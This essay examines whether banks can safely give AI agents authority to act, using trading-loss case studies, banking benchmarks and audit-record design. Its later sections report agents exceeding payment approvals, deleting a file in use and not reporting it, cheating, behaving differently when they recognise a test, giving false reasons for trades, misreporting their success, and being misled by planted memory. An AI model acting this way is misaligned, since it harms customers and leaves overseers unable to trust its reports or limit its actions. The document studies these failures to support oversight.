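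Banks have for centuries delegated decisions to staff they don't fully understand, which suggests that doing so isn't reckless in itself. A manager can't trace how an experienced loan officer reaches a judgment, and often the officer can't either. Banks also depend on suppliers' AI systems, which few firms in the Bank of England's survey claimed to understand in depth. JPMorgan Chase makes a related point in its response to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system. In the bank's experience, it works best to adapt existing risk management to the particular risks of AI, including agents.

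This is a good reply to anyone who demands full understanding, but it doesn't show that a bank can manage with very little. Banks know a great deal about how people fail. Staff get tired, take shortcuts and occasionally steal, and banks have built controls around these habits, such as requiring two people to release a large payment. A puzzled clerk can ask a colleague. Ten clerks rarely make the same mistake on the same day, but a thousand copies of an agent running on one AI model may well do so.

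Existing methods may still be the right place to start, as JPMorgan Chase recommends. But they suit partly understood statistical models mainly because banks can back-test those models and limit each one to a known use, and both are harder to do with an agent.

### Capable agents may cope better than clerks

The worry about unforeseen cases made most sense for software that could only follow written rules. When no rule fits, such a program has no basis for a decision, but an agent can investigate. Suppose the supplier's name on an invoice differs from the name on the payment instruction. A clerk with a manual might reject the payment. A good agent might search the company register, find that the supplier changed its name after a merger last week, and correctly release the money. The agent was also trained on far more text than any clerk has read, so it may handle unforeseen cases better on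 average.

Fraudsters search for unforeseen cases that a bank's agent gets wrong, and once they find one, they can use it against every copy of the agent until somebody notices. A small weakness can therefore cost the bank far more than it would if such cases arose only by chance.

Capability also creates problems. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that an agent may take an unexpected action in pursuit of its assigned goal. The resulting weakness can be hard to spot in real time and can grow worse as the agent keeps working. For example, an agent told to speed up payments might avoid a slow approval step by splitting large payments into small ones. A less capable agent would not have found that route. Wiener saw a similar conflict in wanting a machine to be both intelligent and completely obedient.

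None of this shows that clerks are safer. If an agent makes fewer costly mistakes than they do, counting those caused by attacks, a bank that keeps the clerks for safety accepts more failures. Only tests and experience can show whether a given agent does. Even then, Cao (2026) argues in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions* that capability is only part of the decision, because a bank must also establish the limits of the delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene.

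### Some actions are easy to undo

The contrast between drafts and actions is too sharp. A bank can reopen a closed alert or reverse a transfer between a customer's own accounts, and a bad draft can do as much harm as a bad action if the person who signs it hasn't read it. The risk depends on how long the bank has before the harm becomes permanent, which the bank can partly control, for instance by holding every payment to a new recipient for a day.

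But reversing the original action may not be enough. Damle points out that one misclassified transaction can spread errors through linked systems and other agents. Stephen T, an individual who responded to the FSB's consultation, quotes the board's statement in its own report that overriding or remediating an agent's actions "can be difficult or impossible", and recommends that banks test whether they can switch their agents off. Banks also shouldn't assume they can undo an agent's work if they have never tried.

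### Tested reliability or explanation

People have long disputed whether good test results are enough when nobody can explain how an agent decides. Medicine offers the best case that they are. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it works, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain, but patients benefited from both. Convincing explanations have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy for breast cancer because theory suggested that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

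On this view, a bank should test an agent's results, restrict it to the tasks on which it has passed, and keep testing it. If the bank insists on a system that people can understand and gets a less accurate one, its customers suffer more missed fraud and wrongly blocked payments.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that making a model interpretable does not usually make it less accurate. She defines a black box as a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. She argues that simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful variables in neat columns. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS takes in more than 130 factors, but a model with three short rules about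 age, sex and past offences was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida.

Complexity also makes mistakes more likely. If staff mistype 1% of entries and the errors are independent, about 73% of COMPAS forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A black box is also difficult to combine with outside information. COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this and so can't adjust for it.

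Rudin is equally critical of explaining a black box after the fact, which usually means building a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in one case in ten, and the user can't tell which cases those are. She would rather designers build models that people can follow from the start. She suggests a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Vendors have little reason to choose interpretable models themselves, because they can profit from a complicated secret model without bearing the consequences of its errors. Rudin compares them to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

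Someone who cares only about reliability has no reason to object to an interpretable model that is equally accurate, and Rudin's rule allows a black box when the interpretable model is much less accurate. The two positions therefore disagree about how often interpretability reduces accuracy, and the answer varies within a bank. Credit scores use the kind of data that Rudin has in mind, but agents read emails and contracts, which no short list of rules can do as well. For agents, her rule is most useful when the bank is deciding whether a job needs an agent at all. Damle makes the same point about payroll, which he thinks ordinary scripts often handle better.

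A model can predict accurately in tests and still be unsafe to act on, which matters especially when people delegate action to it. A neural network trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they had asthma. The prediction was accurate, but only because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ratings to decide who needed intensive care would have withheld the treatment that was keeping those patients alive.

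A bank could make the same mistake with payments. Suppose its staff have always examined transfers to one country with special care, and fraudsters have mostly stopped using that route, so the bank's records show very little fraud there. An agent that learns from those records may approve the transfers without the extra checks, and the fraudsters will come back. The records were accurate, but they came from a period when staff checked these transfers. To foresee this, someone has to understand where the data came from, even if nobody can explain the AI model.

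### An excellent record that nobody can explain

A hypothetical agent releases payments for corporate clients. Staff rechecked all 100,000 payments it handled in its first year and found ten errors, none of them costly. The clerks who used to do the work made sixty errors a year. Nobody can explain how the agent decides.

The record is strong evidence about ordinary payments. With no costly errors in 100,000 cases, the true rate is below about 0.003%, or three a year, at the usual 95% confidence level. But suppose only ten of the payments involved a client whose assets a court had frozen, and the agent got all ten right. An agent with a 26% error rate on such payments would still have a 5% chance of getting ten in a row right (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). At the same confidence level, the record therefore rules out only error rates above 26% on payments involving frozen assets.

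The bank should probably use the agent for ordinary payments. Refusing would mean about fifty more errors a year, and having an explanation would not justify them. Payments that involve frozen assets should go to a person. To divide payments this way, the bank has to know which ones are unusual and why they matter, but it does not have to understand the AI model. It also has to keep enough people who can still do the work, which is Dennett's second condition.

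### A documented program with authority to pay

Imagine a program with no AI that pays a supplier's invoice if the invoice matches a purchase order, is for no more than $50,000, and lists the bank account that the company has on file. The documentation gives a reason for every rule, and any overseer can read it in an afternoon.

A fraudster hacks a supplier's email and persuades a clerk to change the account on file. The program then follows its rules and sends the supplier's payments to the fraudster. The overseers fully understand the program but not what is happening in this case. A good agent might have noticed that the request came from an unusual address and asked someone to check it.

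Being able to read a program's rules doesn't help people stop it any faster. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour through conventional software. Wiener's concern that people may not intervene in time applies equally to AI models and rule-based programs.

Documentation still has advantages. The overseers can calculate before the launch that if the program can pay at most 400 invoices before the next morning's check, it can lose no more than $20 million overnight. After the fraud, they can add a rule that delays payments to any new account and be confident that the program will apply it every time. They can be less sure that an agent will follow the same instruction, though the bank can get the same certainty by putting the delay in the payment system, where the agent can't change it.

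### A version that survives the objections

The two cases suggest that an explanation of the system is neither necessary for safe delegation nor sufficient for it. The argument needs to be about what the bank has good reason to expect in the cases that matter. A more defensible version has these premises:

1. The agent will meet some cases that differ in important ways from those in its tests and its record.
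2. For these cases, the bank has no other good ground for confidence, such as an understanding of how the agent works or of why the difference doesn't matter.
3. Nobody with the power to step in is likely to understand what is going wrong before the harm becomes irreversible.
4. The possible loss is more than the bank can accept.

Where all four are true, the bank has no good reason to give the agent authority over those cases.

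In this version of the argument, the bank would be gambling even if the agent happened to get every case right, so the argument does not depend on the agent failing. The same reasoning applies to people, since few banks would let a clerk release large payments alone in the first week. Under this argument, a good record is enough for the cases it covers. The argument also allows for agents that handle new situations better than staff, provided the bank has evidence that they do.

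The premises also show what a bank can change. It can test the agent on more unusual cases, study its own process, slow the action down or reduce the amount at stake. Suppose the agent handles ten $200,000 payments a year that involve frozen assets. At an error rate of 26%, the highest consistent with the record, the expected loss is $520,000 a year if the bank recovers nothing. If the bank limits the agent to releasing $5,000 at a time and sends anything larger to a person, the agent's mistakes on these payments can cost at most $50,000 a year, even if it gets all ten wrong.

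The bank can only send unusual cases to a person if it recognises them as unusual, and some will be of a kind nobody has foreseen. Broader tests may miss those too. A limit on the amount doesn't depend on recognising anything, so it covers them as well, as long as the bank limits the total as well as each payment.

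## Past failures of automated finance

For large trading losses at Knight Capital, JPMorgan and Citigroup, official investigators have established what people understood, when they noticed trouble and what could have stopped it. None of the systems involved was an AI agent, but the losses are still a useful test of the claim that acting without understanding invites failure, because in each case people relied on a system that was doing something they had not intended.

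### Knight Capital

In 2012, Knight Capital accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. It used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges at high speed. On 1 August, SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

In its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the fault back nine years to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg sent small orders to the market until a counter showed that they added up to the customer's full order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. From then on, if anything switched Power Peg on, it would keep sending orders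 even after the customer's order was filled.

In July 2012, Knight updated SMARS for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's old flag, a marker on an order that switches a function on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work. When orders with the flag arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth started Power Peg.

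Staff had a chance to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of them 97 emails that referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. An AI agent might well have helped, because it can read every routine message and flag the unusual ones at little cost.

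When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that Knight used for trades its systems couldn't match to a customer's order. They couldn't tell where the shares were coming from, because the account held positions from several sources. SMARS kept trading while the technology team looked for the fault. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Undoing the latest change is often a sensible first step, but here it caused more orders to activate Power Peg, which was still on those servers too.

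In Wiener's terms, Knight spent most of the 45 minutes trying to understand the fault. Disconnecting SMARS from the exchanges would have stopped the faulty trading even if nobody knew the cause. But nobody had told the technology staff when to do that, and the SEC faulted the firm for having no procedures for such an incident.

Knight did have several controls that might have been expected to stop the orders:

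| Control | Why it didn't stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price (9.5%) | Did not cover orders that arrived before the opening for the opening auction, as these 212 had |
| $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up | No connection to the systems that sent orders |
| Screen for monitoring positions | Gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits, and ran late when trading was heavy |
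| Automatic shutdown after trading losses | Covered only certain strategies of one trading group |

By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others, a total of $6.65 billion, or about $148 million a minute. If Knight had set SMARS to stop automatically when unmatched positions reached $100 million, it would have stopped after about 40 seconds at the average pace. If losses grew in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million.

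The firm's ignorance of its own software started the failure, but the lack of a position limit made it ruinous. The SEC points out that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event, which is true but easier to see in hindsight. An old trading system may contain many forgotten functions, and a firm that tries to find them all will probably miss some, but a position limit protects against those too.

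Knight also had a warning the year before. In October 2011, a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and generated automatic price quotes from it on Monday morning, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added a test-data check to a checklist. But Knight didn't consider whether its other systems might send mistaken orders for other reasons. A bank does much the same if it responds to each of an agent's mistakes by adding a line to the agent's instructions.

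Formal reviews didn't help either. Knight's staff disagreed about whether some of the firm's written procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that they existed. The initial review didn't consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012, the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the SEC's market access rule, under which brokers must control the risks of their connections to exchanges. The rule required a statement that the controls themselves complied.

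Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) had brought under that rule. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings. The trading loss was much larger than the penalty and left Knight with serious capital problems.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion over several months in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that borrowers will default. The traders worked in London for the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits. One trader's positions were so large that competitors called him the London Whale. The bank left the trading to people but relied on a model to measure how risky the trades were.

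JPMorgan set limits on value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day, leaving aside the worst days. The bank left out the worst 5%, so a VaR of $100 million meant that the portfolio was expected to lose more than that on about one day in twenty. In January 2012, trades by the bank's Chief Investment Office pushed the whole bank over its limit for four days. Management raised the limit temporarily, and at the end of the month the office switched to a new VaR model, which roughly halved its reported VaR, from $132 million to $66 million.

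The bank's internal task force reported in January 2013 that the office had pressed the model reviewers to finish quickly. The reviewers knew that employees ran the new model by copying data by hand between spreadsheets, and approved it with a plan to automate the process. The office never completed the plan. When an early error appeared in the model's results, staff treated it as a one-off and didn't look for others.

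One of the errors they missed was in a formula for the relative change in hazard rates, which express how likely a borrower is to default in a given period. The formula should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum:

intended change = (new − old) ÷ ((new + old) ÷ 2)

calculated change = (new − old) ÷ (new + old)

If a rate rose from 2% to 3%, the spreadsheet gave 20% instead of the intended 40%. The result was always half of what it should have been, so rates seemed to move less than they did, which probably lowered the VaR. Anyone who had worked through one example by hand would have found the mistake.

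JPMorgan had a validation process for its value-at-risk (VaR) model, but it didn't provide effective challenge. The people best placed to question the model had reasons not to. The employee who operated it reported to the person who had created it, and the traders benefited from a lower VaR. The Federal Reserve and the OCC had warned about this problem in their model risk guidance less than a year earlier.

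There were many other warnings. A US Senate subcommittee later counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012. By early March, another of the bank's risk measures indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, close to the eventual loss, but a senior risk manager dismissed the figure. The portfolio roughly tripled between the start of January and the end of March, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

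The head of the office ordered the traders to stop on 23 March. By then the positions were too large to sell quickly, so the losses kept growing. On 13 April, the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts that press reports about the trades were a "tempest in a teapot", although the strategy had already lost more than $1 billion.

Knight's staff had 45 minutes to intervene, while JPMorgan's had almost three months before the traders stopped. A longer delay before the harm becomes permanent helps only if someone uses the time to investigate. At JPMorgan, people with the authority to intervene saw many of the warnings and either explained them away or raised the limits.

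Missing understanding and weak limits are hard to separate in this case because the most prominent limit depended on the faulty model. When the new model produced lower risk estimates, the traders could take more risk. A limit on portfolio size would not have depended on the model, though managers could have raised that limit too. Controls on an AI agent can have the same weakness. If an agent passes a payment to an employee only when it rates the payment as risky, the control fails when the agent rates a risky payment as safe.

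The spreadsheet error was only partly to blame. It hid some of the risk, but people chose the trades, and the new model's design also lowered the VaR. Managers dismissed so many other warnings that a correct VaR might not have stopped them either.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities business meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but mistakenly entered an order that created a basket worth $444 billion. The firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, went to a trading algorithm, according to the FCA.

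The trader had seen a pop-up alert but could dismiss it without reading all its warnings. The algorithm then sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. The FCA fined the firm about £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks, fined it a further £33.9 million. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) found breaches of several rules, including one that requires effective controls on algorithmic trading.

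In this case, the missing limit caused nearly all of the damage. The algorithm worked as designed, and nobody needed to understand it better to see that the order was absurd. A control that rejected the whole basket because of its size would have been enough, and better than a warning, which a busy employee can click through.

The algorithm's slow pace prevented a much larger loss. It was designed to sell the basket in portions over the rest of the day, so it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion when the trader stopped it. Citigroup presumably chose this design to avoid pushing prices down, but it also gave the trader time to intervene. Knight's staff did not have that extra time because SMARS was built to trade quickly.

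### Few public cases with AI agents

Well-documented cases of a bank's own AI agent taking a wrong action are hard to find. The closest reports from 2026 concern customers' agents. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) reports that banks have detected such agents inside accounts. EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (2026) reports that some of them appeared to go beyond their users' instructions.

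One reason is that few firms let agents trade, make payments or decide outcomes for customers, as the Bank of England's survey showed. An agent that writes poor code or misfiles a document causes problems, but newspapers seldom report them.

Banks also rarely have to publish such errors. A listed bank has to tell investors about events that matter to its finances, but a $50,000 payment to the wrong supplier is too small to qualify. Banks report serious technology failures to their supervisors, but usually in confidence.

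Bank staff normally record the cost of a mistake as an operational loss, in a standard category such as external fraud, system failure or faulty processing. None of the usual categories is specific to AI agents. If an agent prepares a mistaken payment and an employee approves it, the bank may well record the loss as the employee's error. Even the bank's managers may then be unable to count the losses that involved an agent.

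Some errors, such as wrongly closed money-laundering alerts, may never produce a recorded loss. The lack of public cases of agents failing is therefore weak evidence that they are safe, and it is no evidence that banks are hiding many failures.

Small incidents often become public only because a larger one follows. The SEC's order describes Knight's $7.5 million loss because investigators were looking into the $460 million loss that followed ten months later. Without the second loss, few people outside the firm would probably know the details of the first.

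### From older systems to agents

Failures are also reported far more often than successes. SMARS alone normally handled 1% or more of trading in US-listed shares, and no official report describes the days when it worked. The three cases are therefore good evidence of how large a loss can get and how late people can intervene, but almost no evidence of how often automated systems fail. They also can't show that automation is riskier than relying on people, because the London Whale's trades were human decisions and Citigroup's trouble began with a human typing error.

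Investigators also know what went wrong, so they can almost always find a control that would have prevented the loss. But a firm has to decide in advance which of hundreds of possible controls to pay for. The position limit at Knight and the size limit at Citigroup are more convincing than most recommendations made with hindsight, because a firm could have chosen them without predicting the particular fault.

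These limits would work just as well if the orders came from an AI agent. The warnings and repairs are harder to apply to an agent. Knight's engineers could reproduce the fault because any order with the flag would activate Power Peg on a server with the old code. An agent might mishandle one payment and then handle an identical one correctly. It might also do less damage than SMARS if it stopped after noticing that the customer's order was already complete.

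An agent's failures are also likely to be harder to investigate. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed research on trading agents built on language models and found almost nothing on audits or incident reviews. None of the studies recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. The paper also cites a test, not specific to finance, of methods for diagnosing failures in systems of several agents. The best method identified the agent responsible in 53.5% of the failed runs, but the step that decided the outcome in only 14.2%.

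The SEC could establish why SMARS sent its orders because the reason was in the code. Ren and colleagues point out that the usual record of an agent's orders shows what the agent ordered but not why. Unless a bank has also kept the agent's inputs, memory and the version of the AI model it was running, investigators may have little to go on except the agent's own explanation.

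## What tests, explanations and records reveal about an agent

A bank can test an agent before giving it authority to act, which helps predict what the agent will do. Once the agent is running, the bank can read the explanations it gives, which seem to show why it acted, and keep records that help staff find out afterwards what happened. Each of these is less informative than it looks, and the bank can learn little from any of them about how the agent would handle a case unlike those the bank has tried.

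### Benchmarks for banking work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. Most financial benchmarks have tested research skills. The Finance Agent Benchmark, for instance, has 537 questions written by experts, which agents answer using web search and the SEC's database of company filings. *FinFIRST* (2026), a newer benchmark, criticises it for grading the content of the answer but not how the agent found it. *FrontierFinance* (2026), which covers six kinds of investment research, found that the tools and software around an AI model affected the results as much as the model did. A bank therefore can't assume that its agent will match the published score of the model it uses.

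Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, tested actions as well as answers. The benchmark has 50 tasks at two simulated banks, such as paying off a loan or refunding fees, and agents have to look things up, get approval, move money and update records. In half of the tasks, the agent receives the whole assignment at the start. In the other half, a simulated relationship manager supplies information along the way, approves payments and sometimes changes the instructions. Four AI models attempted each task eight times:

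| AI model | Attempts passed, one assignment | Tasks passed all eight times | Attempts passed, with a manager | Tasks passed all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55% | 32% | 42.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42% | 24% | 44% | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 0% | 36.5% | 4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 34% | 4% | 36.5% | 0% |

An attempt passes only if it meets every scored requirement. In one task, nearly every attempt failed partly because the agent overwrote a note about an earlier review. But many failures would have cost someone money. When refunding a merchant, the agents credited amounts from which fees had already been deducted, then charged the same fees again. All four models made this mistake, in 27 of 32 attempts, and in most cases it left the customer $344.20 short.

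The approval failures matter most for delegated action. Rupawalla checked nine tasks in which the agent needed permission before moving money. Agents moved money in 255 attempts and broke the approval rule in 41 of them, or 16%. In 31 of those 41 attempts the agent had no approval, in five it paid more than the approved amount, and in five it paid slightly less. One agent had permission to transfer only $43,650 but transferred $51,800 after reading that a revised request was still pending.

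In the tasks without a manager, the agents reached an acceptable main decision in 574 attempts but then failed to complete the required actions in 173 of them. A benchmark that graded only the decision would have missed these failures.

These results come from one researcher's set of tasks, and the AI models being tested also helped run the test. Some helped write the tasks, Grok 4.7 played the manager, and GPT-6.1 Sol did much of the grading, although Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with about 98% of its overall pass or fail grades. The scores will probably soon be out of date, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out only a month later. The types of mistake are more useful to a bank, which can check its own agent for them.

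### Reliability over many steps and many runs

Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, its chance of getting 20 steps right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one investigation in five would contain a mistake. In practice, steps are seldom independent. An agent may detect and correct an error, which improves the odds, or an early error may cause more errors through the rest of the task.

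The same calculation applies to repeated runs. An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9⁸), if each run has the same chance of success.

Bank-World shows how much depends on that condition. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 55% of its attempts at the tasks without a manager. If it had a 55% chance on every task, it would pass all eight attempts at a task less than 1% of the time. But its successes were concentrated, so it passed all eight attempts on eight of the 25 tasks (32%) and none on five. Gemini 4 Argon passed 19 of the 25 tasks at least once, but none of them every time. Sol's pattern is much more useful to a bank, which could give it only the tasks it handles consistently. An average score doesn't distinguish between the two patterns.

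Eight successes are still weak evidence about any one task. At the usual 95% confidence level, they rule out only failure rates above 31%. For n clean tests, the highest failure rate p that remains plausible is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 300 tests, p is about 1%, and for 3,000 tests it is about 0.1%. These limits apply only if new alerts resemble the tested ones. If criminals change their methods, the tests provide little evidence of how the agent will handle the new methods.

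A consistent agent can still be wrong. One Bank-World task was to divide $40,000 in cash among three partners, after counting $19,000 of securities and an unpaid debt of $275 that belonged to one of them. Gemini left out the $275 in all eight attempts, so one partner received $165 too much each time. The payments always added up to $40,000, so checking the total would not have revealed the error.

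A bank needs to measure an agent's accuracy as well as its consistency, because an agent can be consistent only because it is too simple to do anything else. Ren and colleagues report that *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) reran agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times. Small AI models repeated themselves almost perfectly but were right only 20 to 42% of the time. The most capable models repeated themselves in 50 to 96% of cases, with varying accuracy.

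### Agents that cheat or recognise a test

Some agents reach their goal in a way nobody intended. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers 20 AI models and reports the share of runs in which each cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space on a shared system. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

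In Gray Swan's runs, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, at 0.8%, compared with 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. These differences are large enough to affect which AI model a bank chooses, but they don't predict every kind of misconduct, so a bank concerned about unauthorised payments should test for those directly. In Bank-World, Grok 4.7 was the only model that never broke the approval rule, while Claude Opus 5.5 broke it in 11 of the 61 attempts in which it moved money.

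Cheating can also spoil a test. The US standards institute NIST (2025) encourages evaluators to search test transcripts for cheating. One form, which NIST calls solution contamination, occurs when an agent solves a task with information it wouldn't have in real work. A bank could easily make this mistake by testing an agent on last year's alerts with the investigators' conclusions still in the case files. The agent could then copy the conclusions and get an excellent score.

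An agent may also behave differently because it recognises a test. While Rupawalla was developing Bank-World, a Gemini agent decided to split a refund into two credits because it reasoned that "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions, and not one". Both methods were acceptable, but the agent was trying to satisfy an imaginary examiner that would not be there in production. Rupawalla removed some obvious clues that the tasks were artificial. A bank can go further by running the agent on live cases without letting its actions take effect, then comparing its choices with those of staff.

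### Why an agent's stated reasons may be wrong

Suppose an agent closes an alert and writes that the recipient is a long-standing supplier. That may be true but have nothing to do with why the agent closed it. An AI model produces explanations the same way it produces any other text, and there is no guarantee that they match the calculations behind its decisions. An explanation that does match is called faithful.

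In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether AI models give faithful accounts of their reasoning. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a faithful account would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse. The experiment still shows that a model can write out detailed reasoning and leave out what changed its answer.

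Ren and colleagues survey research on finance with similar findings. On financial classification tasks, AI models' explanations of which inputs mattered did not match the inputs that drove their answers. In an older experiment, researchers gave GPT-4 inside information while it played a trader. GPT-4 used the information in most runs, but its reports to its manager usually gave another reason for the trade. The strongest instruction against illegal trading reduced the rate of such trades to near zero but did not eliminate them.

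An agent's stated confidence has similar problems. Ren and colleagues cite a test on prediction-market questions in which every AI model was overconfident, and extra reasoning made this worse. JPMorganChase's Ask David calls in an expert only when its confidence is low. An overconfident system that follows this rule will call in experts too rarely.

Agents also misreport what they have done. In one Bank-World task, an agent told a customer that the bank had released its claim on a truck, when it had only asked another department to do so. *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* analyzed 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. Some falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Asking the agent directly may not help. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin,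 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught five leading AI models cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

Written reasoning is still worth reading because it sometimes reveals a problem. The remark about the evaluator came from an agent's own reasoning. Another Bank-World agent noted that the customer had never said how much money to keep for payroll, then put all the money in the operating account without asking. Either passage gives a reviewer good reason to investigate. But an explanation that mentions no problem is much weaker evidence that there is none, because the agent may have left it out.

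A bank can test an explanation by changing the stated reason and seeing whether the decision changes too. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, tested a simple credit model that had denied a loan. Changing any one of three applicant details turned the denial into a referral to a person, as the model's stated reasons had implied. For the closed alert, the bank could copy the case, replace the long-standing supplier with a company registered last month, and run each version 50 times. If the agent closes both equally often, the supplier's history was not the real reason. If it closes the new version much less often, the supplier's history probably mattered, though other reasons may have too.

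Such a test is informative only if the bank still has the version of the agent that made the decision, along with the data it used.

### What a bank has to record

Ren and colleagues propose a simple standard for records: a reviewer should be able to reconstruct a single decision from them without relying on the agent's account. Even the closest studies in their survey recorded only three of the five elements they consider necessary. For an agent that closes alerts or makes payments, a bank would need roughly the following:

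| What to store | What a reviewer can check with it |
|---|---|
| Version and settings of the AI model | Whether a vendor update explains a different answer today |
| Prompt, including the bank's standing instructions | What task the agent received |
| Data the agent saw, with times and sources | Whether the facts were correct and available at the time |
| Tool calls and the responses to them | Which steps the agent took or skipped |
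| The agent's memory and changes to it | Whether an earlier error carried over into this case |
| Policy in force, including thresholds and limits | Whether the agent had permission to act |
| Approvals and overrides by staff | Who released the action |
| Confirmation from outside, such as a bank statement | Whether the action happened as the agent reported |

The bank has to keep the responses to an agent's tool calls as well as the requests. If the agent looked up a customer's address in March and the customer moved in May, the same query in June returns a different address. *Replayable Financial Agents* therefore distinguishes rerunning an agent on stored responses, which tests the agent, from rerunning it on live data, where a different result could come from changes in the agent or in the data.

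Reviewers can easily overlook an agent's memory. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which false information planted in a trading agent's memory persisted from one session to the next. A reviewer with only the last session's records would see a reasonable decision based on false information, but not where that information came from.

The agent also must not be able to change the log. Ren and colleagues treat any record an agent can rewrite as the agent's own testimony, however detailed. Outside confirmation is the strongest evidence because the agent has no control over it. In their invented example, an agent believes it has bought 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800.

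Good records show what the agent saw and did, and whether it had permission. That is often enough for a bank to correct a mistake and compensate a customer. But the records don't show why the agent chose one action over another, because they don't include the AI model's internal calculations.

### When a bank can't replay a decision

Han is concerned with what happens months later, when an examiner asks about a loan that an agent rejected. Han calls the shortfall between the evidence that the decision requires and the evidence the bank still has the "Verifiability Gap":

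gap = evidence required − evidence available, or zero if the bank has enough

The more authority an agent has, the more records the bank needs to keep of its work. An agent that summarises a loan application needs fewer records than one that rejects it, even if both run on the same AI model. Explanations and replay can both supply evidence. The bank can decide to store data and messages, but replay also depends on the company that hosts the AI model.

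To test that dependence, Han gave 32 invented cases in lending, trading, money laundering and portfolio management to four successive releases of Claude Opus over 185 days. The second release made the same decisions as the first. The third and fourth each changed three of those decisions, though not the same three. Every change was towards caution, such as holding a share instead of buying it. The newer decisions may well have been better, but a bank that had acted on the old ones could no longer reproduce them all, even though it had changed nothing itself.

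Hosted providers also withhold some of the controls that make replay easier. Temperature controls how randomly an AI model chooses the next piece of text, and Claude Opus 5 rejects requests that set it to zero. Han notes that Anthropic never offered control over the seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. The bank also can't keep a copy of the model, because it doesn't receive the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's behaviour.

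The practical importance of this is less clear. With its default settings, Claude Opus 5 gave its usual answer in 959 of 960 runs. In the other run, it referred a loan that was a clear approval, giving a plausible argument about one late payment. Han rightly treats this as proof that a hosted model can deviate and does not estimate a rate from it. A small model on Han's own computer gave the same answer in all 320 runs with the temperature at zero. With neither control set, only 83% of its answers matched its usual answer for each case, and this fell to 74% when ten agents shared the work.

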